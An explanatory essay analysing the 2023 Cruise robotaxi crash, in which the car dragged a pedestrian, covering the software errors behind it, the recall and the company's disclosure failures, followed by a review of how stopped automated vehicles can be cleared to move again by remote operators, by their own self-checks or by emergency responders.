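Cruise had programmed more than one response to a collision. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car would pull over out of traffic in many cases and stay where it was in others. The choice depended on who or what was involved, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The visible parts of Exponent's report describe the logic in roughly these steps:

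1. Compare data from several sources with a varying threshold, and register a collision if they exceed it.
2. Sort the object into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or vulnerable road users and other small objects. An unidentified object goes into the second group.
3. Decide whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the objects' tracked positions just before it.
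4. Estimate the severity and choose a response. An emergency stop keeps the car where it is. An "outermost lane stop" lets it move out of active traffic first.

On October 2, the software got these results:

| Question | Software's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Has there been a collision? | Yes | Yes |
| What kind of object was it? | One to treat as a vulnerable road user | A pedestrian |
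| Where was the impact? | The side | The front |
| Which response applies? | Outermost lane stop | Emergency stop |
| Is the car already in the outermost lane? | No | Yes |

The second step worked as intended. The software treated any unidentified object as a possible person, so its failure to recognize the pedestrian did not change its response. The third step failed, and according to Exponent, the root cause of the second movement was that the software mistook the collision for a side impact.

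Even if the collision had been a side impact, that wouldn't have established that the car could move safely, because a cyclist who clips a door can still fall in front of a rear wheel. Cruise presumably judged side impacts less serious because someone who brushes against the side of a car is less likely to be under it.

The last error was a mislabeled lane edge in the map. An outermost lane stop requires the car to be in the outermost lane. The car already was, with only a bike lane behind flexible posts to its right, but because of the mislabeling the software rejected the position and drove the car on to find another. With a correct map, the car would probably have stayed where it was, even though the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Koopman argues that mapping errors are inevitable and that a car has to be safe despite them.

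Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car had flagged its right front camera for recalibration that morning, and technicians finished the work almost ten hours before the collision. The car's monitoring showed no degraded state just before the crash. The cause was therefore mainly a functional insufficiency, in that the design couldn't handle a person lying close to the bumper. The wrong map label is a data error and fits this category less neatly, but a design is similarly insufficient if one wrong label can set the car moving after it has hit someone.

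### The second fallback

According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's cars were programmed to look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet (30 meters) or one full block when pulling over. This one stopped after 20 feet because of a separate check on its wheels.

The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion and made the left rear wheel slip. The difference between its rotation and that of the other three wheels built up until the car entered a degraded state. According to detailed notes on Cruise's filing by Luu, a software engineer, the system flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor. The sensor was working, and the speeds differed because the wheel was spinning on the pedestrian's leg. The second fallback was therefore the right response, although a wrong diagnosis triggered it.

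The second stop was also slow. The car had been moving for four seconds before the mismatch triggered a stop, and it took another three seconds to come to rest. Exponent describes an "immediate stop", but Koopman points out that the matching category in Cruise's own list of degraded states calls for slowing down gradually, which fits the timing better. The car was traveling at no more than 7.7 mph, so its average deceleration over those three seconds was at most 1.2 meters per second squared. It had averaged about 4.3 in the first stop, and braking at that rate again would have stopped it in less than a second.

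The wheel check was useful because it didn't depend on the object tracking that had failed, but it was designed to detect a broken sensor, not a trapped person. If the car had treated any wheel slip shortly after a collision as a sign that someone might be underneath, it could have started to stop two seconds earlier, when its traction control reacted. The car's rocking might have been another clue. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, noticed in data from the remote-assistance center that the picture moved vertically while the car drove forward. By 3:45 the next morning, he had concluded from the data that the pedestrian was under the car while it moved.

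### What could have prevented each injury

The pedestrian was hit by the Nissan, hit and run over by the Cruise car, and then dragged. Nothing the Cruise car did could have prevented the Nissan's impact. Three changes to the Cruise car's behavior could have reduced the later harm:

| Change | Harm it could have prevented | Harm that would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Braking earlier | The Cruise car's impact and everything after it, or part of the impact's force | The Nissan's impact |
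| Staying still after the first stop | The dragging | Both impacts, and being trapped under the car |
| Waiting for remote staff | The dragging, if they realized she was there | Both impacts, and being trapped under the car |

The Cruise car could have braked earlier at several points, and Koopman starts with the crosswalk. While the pedestrian was in the car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman considers this inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to reduce their speed or take "any other action" needed to protect the pedestrian. Because the law allows that alternative, a violation isn't certain. If the car had held 13.5 mph after she left its lane, it would have been about 6.5 meters further back when she landed, with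 roughly 1.5 seconds to detect her before it had to brake.

The Cruise car's next opportunity to avoid hitting the pedestrian came when the Nissan hit her. The car was then about 23 meters from the point where it would hit her 2.9 seconds later. If it had begun to brake after half a second, at a moderate 4 meters per second squared, it would have stopped within 12 meters. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Its reasons may be in the blacked-out pages, but this conclusion is hard to reconcile with its published figures. Braking whenever a car in the next lane hits a pedestrian would also cause little disruption, because such collisions are rare.

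The last opportunity came when she landed in the lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact. Exponent calculates that the car could still have avoided her if it had sent a braking command at that moment. It was 6.55 meters away and moving at 8.2 meters per second. With a brake delay of 0.28 seconds and a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared (illustrative values that fit Exponent's result), the stopping distance is

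$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 8.2\times 0.28 + \frac{8.2^2}{2\times 8} \approx 6.5\ \text{m}.$$

Koopman is right that the car could physically have stopped in time, but only by reacting instantly, which leaves no time to recognize her. With the same values, a braking command sent 0.2 seconds later would have reduced the impact speed from 18.6 to about 11 mph, and the car would have hit her with little more than a third of the energy. By then, a milder impact was a more realistic goal than avoiding her.

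Exponent argues that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her either. It allows 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night and just over a second to brake, a total longer than the 2.9 seconds available. For expected hazards, Exponent uses a response time of 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. A driver who had already noticed a pedestrian stranded in front of the Nissan might have responded that quickly, and could then have barely stopped in time.

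Keeping the car stopped would have been a much simpler change. It would have required no better tracking or faster reaction, because the car had already stopped and treated the object as a possible person. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have known that something had hit the car and wouldn't have driven on without investigating. Staying still would have prevented all of the dragging, although firefighters would still have had to lift the car off the pedestrian.

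It is less clear how much the dragging worsened her injuries. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote that the pullover increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it, while Koopman says it undoubtedly made her injuries much worse. The pullover did not help traffic, because the car was already in the outermost lane and ended up in the same one. Emergency crews told Cruise's remote staff several times to keep the car there.

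The car would have had to wait only a few seconds for remote staff. In Koopman's timeline, staff at Cruise's remote-assistance center in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, while it was still moving. Cruise also told the DMV that they were connected during the movement, but Luu's notes include a message in which Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved before they connected. In either case, they connected too late to prevent the car from setting off, and Cruise told the DMV that they had no input until its final stop.

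The remote staff may have had enough information to keep the car still. According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one operator saw the pedestrian flung onto the car's hood and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel couldn't interview either of them. But Cruise's incident team, apparently using information from the remote staff, first classified the crash as a minor collision and didn't upgrade it to a major one for almost two hours. An operator with the same first impression might have approved the pullover. Waiting for an operator's approval would therefore have protected the pedestrian less reliably than a rule that kept the car still.

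The staff could also have called for help. A bystander's call reached emergency dispatchers two minutes after the crash, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors contacted them.

### Koopman's criticism of Exponent

Koopman mainly objects that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. When the car accelerates toward a pedestrian in a crosswalk, Exponent treats it as a highly capable machine that can rely on its predictions. When the car fails to predict the Nissan's collision or loses track of the pedestrian, Exponent judges it as an immature system facing something unusual. For the impact, Exponent compares the car with a human driver who couldn't have reacted in time.

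This is a fair criticism of Exponent's account of the first impact. Robotaxi companies promote their cars as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so a human's reaction time is a low standard for judging them when those abilities are needed. The criticism applies less to the dragging, where Exponent's comparison with a human driver counted against its own client.

Koopman's reconstruction also has a weak point, because it relies on the remote operator's recorded remark to place the pedestrian at least partly on the Cruise car's hood before the car ran over her. Exponent concluded from the video that she landed face down in the lane. The operator may have confused the two cars, because the pedestrian had been on the Nissan's hood moments earlier. Koopman also acknowledges having to assume that the blacked-out material doesn't contradict the rest, and recommends reading both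 reports as the most favorable picture Cruise could present.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If the crash was a freak event, correcting the collision logic may be enough. Cruise employees took this view the next day. After the DMV asked whether the car should have anticipated the Nissan's collision, a company lawyer called the question an "insane hypothetical", although the collision had just happened. Koopman argues that a developer's sense of what is reasonable can't replace methodical hazard analysis, and that robotaxis will keep meeting situations their designers thought too unlikely to consider. Koopman also believes Cruise removed its human safety drivers too early. A driver in the car could have prevented the dragging and might have slowed before the first impact.

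Koopman also suggests that Cruise's cars may have been designed to pull over so quickly because critics had attacked the company for robotaxis that blocked streets, as in North Beach. This is an inference, and Koopman doesn't cite a design document or a witness for it. It has some support, since Cruise wrote in its recall report that the post-collision maneuver was meant to minimize "safety risks and other disruption", so keeping traffic moving was at least one of its aims. The dates count somewhat against it. The recall covers software going back to October 2021, almost two years before the North Beach stop, so criticism of that event can't explain why the collision system existed, though it could have influenced later changes.

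### The recall and the federal investigation

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems under recall number 23E-086. Cruise described the defect as the car pulling over after a collision when it should have stayed still, such as when a pedestrian is low on the ground in its path. "Defect" is a legal term here and doesn't conflict with Exponent's finding that nothing had broken.

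Cruise responded with a software update to its collision detection system and said that the updated car "would have remained stationary" on October 2. It had already installed the update in test cars with human supervisors, and promised to install it in the driverless fleet before that fleet returned to the road. Cruise claimed only that the update would have prevented the dragging, not that the car would have braked earlier or kept track of the pedestrian, so she would still have ended up underneath.

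The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Three weeks later, Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of this defect (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023). If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day (an illustrative figure), the fleet would cover about 35 million miles a year, and one such collision could be expected every three and a half months to three years. A collision that is very rare for a single car can therefore still be too frequent for a fleet. Cruise paused its driverless service on October 26, the day it reached this estimate, and also cited the DMV's suspension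 of its permits two days earlier.

NHTSA had opened an investigation, PE23-018, on October 16 into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians, a broader issue than the recall addressed. Besides two reported crashes, investigators had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

NHTSA closed the investigation on January 14, 2025. It had analyzed 2,759 reports that Cruise supplied, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of these were collisions, three of which caused injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. NHTSA said it closed the case because the recall addressed the car's behavior after a collision and Cruise had since ceased business operations. The recall didn't settle questions about the cars' behavior before a collision, including whether they should speed up toward someone in a crosswalk,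 but NHTSA had little reason to pursue them with no Cruise software left on public roads.

### What Cruise disclosed, and the end of its service

By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees, including senior leaders, had heard about the dragging. In meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and wait for questions. A poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Only the city's transport, police and fire officials saw it clearly and asked about it. Cruise also kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, and it left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging. Quinn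 Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and its owner, General Motors, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish an intent to mislead them. The firm didn't interview the regulators.

Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut its workforce by 24%. In January 2024, it offered $75,000 to settle the Public Utilities Commission's case, while the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were investigating, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports. In November, it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000. That admission is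 hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's more lenient conclusion. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

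## Moving a stopped vehicle again

The Cruise car moved again 0.05 seconds after it had stopped, too soon for anyone to check whether it should. More often the car waits, and somebody has to decide what it does next. Research on minimal risk maneuvers (MRMs) mostly doesn't cover what happens after the stop. *Automated vehicles*, an August 2026 study by Wolfgang Kröger of ETH Zurich and Leon Johann Brettin of TU Braunschweig, is an exception. It covers privately owned cars that drive themselves on approved roads, with a remote operator on call. After a stop, the operator can leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp", which means drive a short way to a better place with reduced abilities. If none of these works, somebody has to fetch the car.

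### Why the car stopped

The right choice depends on why the vehicle stopped. Kröger and Brettin list 27 reasons in three groups. The last column below is an inference from their list.

| Group | Reasons | Examples | What has to change before the car drives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving failures within the operational design domain (ODD) | 17 | A crash, a hardware fault, a failed power supply, a lost radio link, flash ice, roadworks | The fault is repaired or a backup covers it, or conditions improve |
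| ODD limits | 4 | Leaving the ODD without a driver taking over, unreliable sensor information | The car is back within its limits, or a person drives |
| Events not considered in the design | 6 | A hazard worse than the designers assumed, a combination nobody imagined, passengers misbehaving | Somebody works out what happened |

The groups overlap, since poor road markings count as a driving failure but incorrect markings count as an ODD limit, and a sensor that delivers no useful data could belong to either. The driving failures also include both faults, such as a dead power supply, and weather that a car without faults can't handle. An operator therefore needs the specific reason for the stop, but the car may report the wrong one, as the Cruise car did when it flagged a failed wheel-speed sensor.

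### A failed power supply, question by question

Kröger and Brettin built "scenario trees" for five of the reasons during two brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants. Each tree starts from one cause and branches at a series of yes-or-no questions, and each chain of answers leads to an end state. Their printed example is a failure of the internal power supply. The tree here applies the same method to an invented case, with its own order of questions.

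An electric car on a highway loses the converter that feeds its 12-volt systems from the main battery. The drive motor still has power, but the computers, sensors, steering and brakes now run on a backup battery. They draw 1.5 kilowatts from its 300 watt-hours of usable energy, so it will last 12 minutes. The road has no shoulder, and the car stops in the slow lane, 500 meters before an emergency bay.

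1. Is the car still in contact? If it isn't, the operator has only its last reported position and can't tell a dead battery from a dead radio. The operator has to alert the police and send somebody.
2. Could the car have hit anyone, or could someone be in front of it or under it? Unless the answer is a clear no, it stays put.
3. Has the main supply come back, and does the car pass its self-checks? If so, it can return to traffic when there is a gap. If the backup has meanwhile run down, the car would be driving without a reserve, and a short trip to the bay is wiser.
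4. If the supply is still out, can the car stay where it is until help arrives? On a wide shoulder it usually can, and the operator sends a technician or a tow truck.
5. If it can't stay, do the steering, brakes and sensors work, and will the backup outlast the trip with some margin? If so, the car limps to the bay. Otherwise it has to stay, with its hazard lights on, while the operator asks the police to close the lane.

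In this case, the answers favor limping. At 30 kilometers per hour, the trip takes one minute and uses 25 watt-hours of backup energy. Each minute spent waiting for an operator uses the same amount, so after 11 minutes the vehicle can no longer make the trip. Switching off the cameras and computers would save energy, but then the operator couldn't see anything.

In most of the cases the participants worked through, the car could begin its minimal-risk maneuver and reach a minimal-risk condition. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or exceeding its own design limits, which raises the question of whether somebody should monitor it continuously from outside. Many event sequences ended with the car temporarily back on the road, sometimes with a partly defective automated driving system. The questions have no probabilities attached, so the trees can show that such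 sequences are possible but not how often they would occur.

### Staying, returning or limping

Limping sounds reckless, but standing in a live lane also exposes the car to traffic. Suppose vehicles pass at a rate of $q$ per second and a speed of $u$, and the car limps a distance $L$ at speed $w$. The number of vehicles that catch up with it on the way is

$$N = qL\left(\frac{1}{w} - \frac{1}{u}\right).$$

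If traffic moves at speed $u$ with a flow of $q$ vehicles per unit time, a faulty vehicle limping a distance $L$ at a lower speed $w$ is approached from behind by $qL(1/w - 1/u)$ vehicles. If it stands still for a time $t$, $qt$ vehicles approach it. The two numbers are equal when $t = L(1/w - 1/u)$. With traffic at 100 kilometers per hour, limping 500 meters at 30 kilometers per hour brings as many vehicles up behind it as standing still for 42 seconds. Waiting half an hour for a tow truck would bring more than 40 times as many, each closing at 100 kilometers per hour instead of 70.

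This model treats every approaching vehicle as equally dangerous and leaves out the dangers of the movement itself. Kröger and Brettin name three: the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane, drivers who expect the car to stay put may be confused when it moves, and the operator could lose the connection halfway and leave the car somewhere worse. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, the SAE taxonomy J3016 only refers to a failure mitigation strategy, such as stopping in the lane, for a lost connection during remote driving. A faulty car moved by remote control may therefore stop again in the kind of place it was being moved from.

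A highway shoulder is usually the least risky place for a stopped car, and the car may do best to stay there even after the reason for the stop has gone. A car that stopped for heavy rain, for example, still has to join fast traffic from a standstill once the rain has passed. Accelerating at 2.5 meters per second squared, it takes 11 seconds to reach 100 kilometers per hour, and traffic already at that speed gains about 150 meters on it in that time.

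On city and country roads, speed differences are smaller and drivers are more used to stopped cars. Kröger and Brettin still recommend that the operator try to move the car out of the lane, unless moving it adds more risk than it removes. Once the car is at the side of the road, there is normally time to have it collected. But traffic around a parked car can change, so they advise ending even a roadside stop as soon as possible.

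### When every option is too risky

The MRM may work as designed and still leave the car where both staying and moving are unacceptably risky. Suppose the car in the example has stopped on a long bridge in fog, with a steering fault and no bay within reach. Staying may lead to a high-speed collision, and moving may send the car into the next lane. Kröger and Brettin write that the operator "must choose between two unacceptable options", which they say could cause legal problems. An acceptance threshold cannot settle the choice, because both options fail it. The operator can only compare the risks and take the lesser one, or make one option safer by having the bridge closed.

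Two remedies have been suggested, and both must be in place before the car stops. One is to restrict the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the car may drive itself, so that it never drives where a minimal-risk maneuver would end in an unacceptable state. The other is to let a damaged car drive further before it stops. Restricting the ODD makes sense for mapped hazards, such as a long bridge without a shoulder, but doing so strictly would close many useful roads to automated cars. It also can't prevent every bad stop, because a car can break down completely on any road. Driving further requires backup steering, brakes and power that last through the longest stretch without a safe place to stop, so this remedy depends mostly on what the manufacturer is willing to pay for.

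### Who may let the car go

The rules differ on who has to agree before the car moves. The table follows Kröger and Brettin's account of them.

| Rules | Who clears the car to leave | Who moves it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 23793-1 (voluntary) | A person always has to interact with the system | Open; the operator may be on board or remote |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The ADS through self-checks, an operator on board or at a distance, or both | The manufacturer describes the procedure in the operating manual |
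| German law | A "technical supervisor" checks the maneuver the ADS proposes and accepts it, or picks one of several | The ADS; if the car asks for an alternative, a person can suggest one, which the ADS must accept |
| Swiss law | An operator, in the same way as in Germany | The ADS; if it can't, only a driver at the vehicle |

A car that relied only on self-checks before moving again could therefore meet the EU regulation but not the ISO standard. The Swiss ordinance is the strictest about who takes over the driving. In its notes on the draft, the Swiss Federal Roads Office (ASTRA) also required every driverless vehicle to have an approved route and an operator supervising it. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) reports that Germany still prohibited remote driving as of March 2025. Germany's separate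 regulation on remote driving is newer.

Under the EU regulation, a car may leave its MRC only after confirmation that the cause "is no longer present". This test seems both too strict and too weak. Read literally, it would keep the car with the failed converter in the slow lane until a tow truck came, because its fault persists, even though limping to the bay would be much safer. The cause may also disappear while the danger remains, as when a sensor recovers after someone has sat down against the bumper. After a collision, it isn't obvious what "no longer present" would mean. A better test would be whether the path is clear, whether the car can complete the particular movement with what still works, and whether moving is less risky than staying.

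Kröger and Brettin found no detailed specification for leaving a minimal risk condition (MRC) in EU, German, Swiss or US rules, or in the two main ISO safety standards. The rules do not specifically address removing a car whose fault nobody can fix on the spot, or partial failures, such as a car that drives normally but has lost its backup power. The study does not cover further questions about fleets, such as whether a shoulder has room for several cars that stop together.

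### What limits the remote operator

A remote operator has to understand a scene that the ADS couldn't handle, make sure the cause is gone, plan a way back into traffic, possibly take control, and then hand it back. Some of this would be hard even for someone at the scene. The operator also works mainly from data supplied by the stranded car, so a power failure can cut off the cameras when they are most needed. Where a remote operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept, the EU regulation requires a view of the car's interior and surroundings, but this doesn't clearly include the space underneath. By comparison, a person resetting a robot arm should be able to see the danger zone directly.

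Delay matters as soon as the car moves. If the camera image takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.3 seconds to return (illustrative values), a car moving at 30 kilometers per hour travels 5 meters before it responds to something the operator sees. Delay is less of a problem when the operator only approves a maneuver and the ADS carries it out, but the ADS must still work.

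Network coverage is also a practical obstacle to remote recovery. In Bern, the logistics company Planzer and the start-up Loxo have been running a delivery van without anyone behind the wheel since May 2026. A supervisor in the passenger seat can trigger an emergency stop, and a remote supervisor monitors only that van. Björn Lindner of Planzer told the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences that a stable, fast connection isn't yet available everywhere (SATW's *Between a breakthrough and key security issues*). The pilot hasn't yet tested remote recovery, because the van made no minimal-risk maneuvers outside planned tests in the first few weeks, and the supervisor on board would have handled the return to traffic.

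Assigning one supervisor to each vehicle removes most of the savings from automation, and operators of large fleets don't work that way. Wolf and colleagues cite an argument that one person can't support a single vehicle while overseeing a fleet, because understanding the scene takes too much attention. They therefore separate a fleet manager, who watches for problems and assigns them, from a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. A field operator goes to the vehicle if remote help fails. In a small fleet, one person could switch between the two remote roles. Their framework assumes that the car always reaches a suitable minimal-risk condition safely, so it doesn't cover cases where an operator finds a car stopped in an unacceptable place.

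Long quiet periods make the operator's task harder. An operator may do almost nothing for hours and then have to make a safety-critical decision within a minute or two, perhaps at the end of a night shift and in a situation that no training covered. Kröger and Brettin consider errors likely under these conditions, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience. This is plausible and agrees with older automation research they cite, but they did not measure reaction times or error rates. Those figures are needed to determine how many cars one operator can safely look after.

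### What police and firefighters can do

Some timings for help at the scene are public. When a Waymo car obstructed an emergency vehicle after the shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer reached it about 30 seconds into a bystander's video and scanned a code on its side to contact the company. About 30 seconds later, the officer was in the driver's seat. Disengaging the ADS and driving the car into a parking garage took nearly another minute, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted less than three minutes.

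The officer was following a procedure in Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025). For the Jaguar I-PACE, the guide treats keeping the car still and moving it as separate tasks.

A crew can keep a stopped Waymo car still without permission. The car won't drive itself if a door is open, an airbag has deployed, the car is in Park, or the parking brake is on. The manual controls for Park and the parking brake don't work in autonomous mode, so the practical method is to open a door and leave it open. If the doors are locked, the crew can ask Waymo to unlock them or, in an emergency, break a window. The crew should also chock the wheels, because the car can roll regardless of what the software is doing.

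To move a stopped Waymo vehicle, a responder must ask Waymo staff to authorize manual mode. The responder calls the hotline or presses a button on the steering wheel, then gives a name and agency. The gear selector and start-stop button have no effect until staff authorize the change. If the responder can change gear, the vehicle is in manual mode.

This asymmetry makes sense after a collision, when the worst mistake is to let the car move, but it is a problem when the car is blocking an ambulance. The Austin officer got through at once, but the San Francisco dispatchers waited on hold during the power outage. If responders can't reach Waymo in an emergency, the guide allows them to move the car by any appropriate means, though this will probably damage its sensors.

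Crews can disable a Waymo car by cutting two cables at the 12-volt battery under the hood, but the car needs that battery to shift out of Park or release the parking brake. If firefighters cut the cables to keep the car from moving, they may then have to drag it. For normal recovery, Waymo recommends a flatbed truck, with the car's electrical system on and the key inside the car.

These instructions apply to one model from one company. Waymo has a separate guide for its newer Ojai. The company says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person. Texas requires commercial operators to file a plan for first responders (TxDMV, *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation*, 2026), and in February 2026 it listed 18 plans from 16 companies (Texas Department of Public Safety, *Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Firefighters are unlikely to remember 18 procedures,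 so a common way to immobilize and release any driverless vehicle would probably help more than further training on each one.

### Automatic recovery or human confirmation

A car that could decide for itself when it was safe to move again would avoid many of these problems. It would need no radio link or free operator, it could act within seconds, and its performance wouldn't decline after hours of inactivity. Kröger and Brettin think an improved automated driving system could check its own condition, then plan and carry out its exit from a minimal risk condition. They see operating without outside help as the long-term goal, but they expect higher costs and remaining uncertainty, and consider human help indispensable while such cars are being introduced.

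Human confirmation can help because the ADS may be wrong about why it stopped. Running the same software again on the same data will probably repeat the mistake. A person adds protection only by noticing something the software missed, which is more likely if they see the raw camera images and a record of the last few seconds than if they see only the software's summary and a "continue" button.

The balance can be put roughly in numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that the car wrongly considers its path clear, $c$ the fraction of these errors that an operator catches, $t$ the extra wait, and $\lambda$ the probability per minute that another vehicle hits the waiting car. If both accidents are equally harmful, confirmation is worth the wait when

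$$cp > \lambda t.$$

With invented values of $c = 0.8$, a wait of 2 minutes and $\lambda$ of 1 in 100,000, the threshold for $p$ is 1 in 40,000. If a car paused for a passing shower and has working sensors and an open view, its $p$ may well be below that, and it could leave by itself. After an unexplained impact, $p$ could be 1 in 100, which is 400 times the threshold, so the car should wait for a person. If the cameras don't show what is under the car, that person has to be at the scene.
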